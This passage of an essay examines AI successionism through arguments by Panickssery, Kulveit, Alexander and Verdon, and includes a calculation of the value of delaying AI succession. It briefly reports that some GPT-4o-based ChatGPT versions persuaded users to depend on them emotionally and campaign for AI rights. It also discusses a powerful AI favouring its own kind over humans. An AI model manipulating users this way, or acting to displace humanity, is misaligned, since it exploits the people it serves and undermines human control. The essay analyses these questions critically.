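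A successionist can also say that she feels no such loyalty. Another critic of human partiality felt no more attached to humans 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, since neither would resemble people today. Panickssery can't refute a feeling, but she doesn't need to, because people who don't care about having descendants are free not to have any but have no right to make that choice for 8 billion others, most of whom do care.

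However, if her principle allows people to favour their own kind, it presumably allows AIs to favour theirs. People can use it to justify defending their place in the world, but it gives a powerful AI no reason to respect that place. It is therefore a good argument against building such an AI carelessly, but it doesn't help after someone has done so.

One of her readers suggested a compromise in which people who want ordinary human lives could have everything within a billion light years, and people with grander plans could have the rest of the reachable universe. This would not help people who die before the division takes effect. Another reader replied that ordinary people do not want to risk everything they care about to give someone else a small chance of utopia.

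### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit asks why anyone finds successionism attractive, leaving aside whether it is true. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* starts from the discomfort of people who build AI. Most of them know the basic arguments that it could be disastrous but build it anyway, and almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. It is also sad to think that machines may soon outdo everything people are proud of, and frightening to think about extinction. People have also learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better.

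Kulveit thinks ideas spread when they relieve this kind of tension, much as rumours spread when people are anxious. Successionism relieves all of it at once, since people building AI who accept it can see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and believe the future will be good. It combines existing ideas: contempt for human failings, the fight against prejudice, the picture of AIs as children, and the belief that history has a direction. He adds that AIs may help spread it, because chatbots that claim to be conscious win sympathy and attention.

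Kulveit's theory assumes that the tension is widespread and that successionism is a common way to resolve it, but he offers no survey evidence for either claim. He says successionism is less common than other justifications, such as "it's better if the good guys develop AGI". His theory also can't show that successionism is false, since people may believe a true thing because it comforts them.

One commenter complained that someone could write almost the same essay about AI safety, whose followers can see themselves as the few who understand the danger and might save the world. The commenter thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had similar worries about what he called the "doom memeplex", and accepted that he could have used several examples. Accelerationists also explain their opponents' psychology. Verdon told Hsu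 that doomers can't live with uncertainty, so they would rather settle on an outcome they can control, and that obsessing over catastrophe makes it more likely.

The arguments in Kulveit's appendix are better than his diagnosis. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that whatever succession happens by default will be good. He also warns against confusing skill at persuasion with moral wisdom. Some versions of ChatGPT built on GPT-4o had already persuaded users to depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, and hardly anyone would want that model to run the future. A successionist who insists on a worthy successor, as Dan Faggella does, can accept both points but then has to explain how people would recognise one.

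### Safety advocates who would accept a successor

Panickssery believes that a large fraction of the AI safety community would also let a sufficiently good AI replace humanity, which would weaken the counter-charge against accelerationists. She says this would concern her greatly if she did not think the risk of extinction from AI was low. Nobody has measured the fraction, but the view follows easily from the belief, common among effective altruists, that what matters is the welfare of conscious beings, whatever they are made of. One onlooker described the quarrel between e/acc and its opponents as "transhumanist infighting".

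If accepting a successor to humanity amounts to abandoning it, some of the people who accuse accelerationists of doing so have done it too. They differ from Verdon mainly in the conditions they would want met first.

| Person | Would they accept AI in humanity's place? | What would have to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Panickssery | Only if human extinction were almost inevitable anyway | People would have to have no better option |
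| Kulveit | Perhaps, in the distant future | Humanity becomes much wiser, then chooses it after reflection |
| Alexander | Yes, for some kinds of AI | People make AIs that are conscious and trustworthy and do not use force |
| Verdon | Yes, as one of several futures | Nothing in particular, since he expects competition to favour conscious minds |

These requirements matter even to someone who thinks AIs could be far more valuable than people. As before, let *k* be the value of a conscious AI civilisation compared with a human one, and *q* the chance that it would be conscious. Replacing humanity now is worth *qk* on average. If people first find out whether the AIs are conscious, they can keep the future for themselves when the answer is no, but they lose a fraction *ε* of the future by waiting. Waiting is worth (1 − *ε*)(*qk* + 1 − *q*), which is the better choice whenever

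*ε* < (1 − *q*) / (*qk* + 1 − *q*)

If *k* is 1,000 and *q* is 50%, it is worth giving up as much as 0.1% of the future to find out. In a billion-year future, that is about a million years of research. Someone who is 99% sure that the AIs would be conscious should still be willing to wait about 10,000 years. The calculation assumes that humanity survives the wait and that scientists can answer the question, and both are doubtful. Even so, a successionist who cares about consciousness has a strong reason to want AI developed slowly, and on this point her interests match Yudkowsky's.

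Verdon would reject the calculation because he doesn't believe anyone can arrange the wait. He told Hsu that China and the United States would both secretly break an agreement to pause, and that enforcing one would take a world government with control over every computer. He expected such a government to use its own AI to manipulate the public until democracy was "a pure illusion", and said he "would rather die than let that outcome happen".
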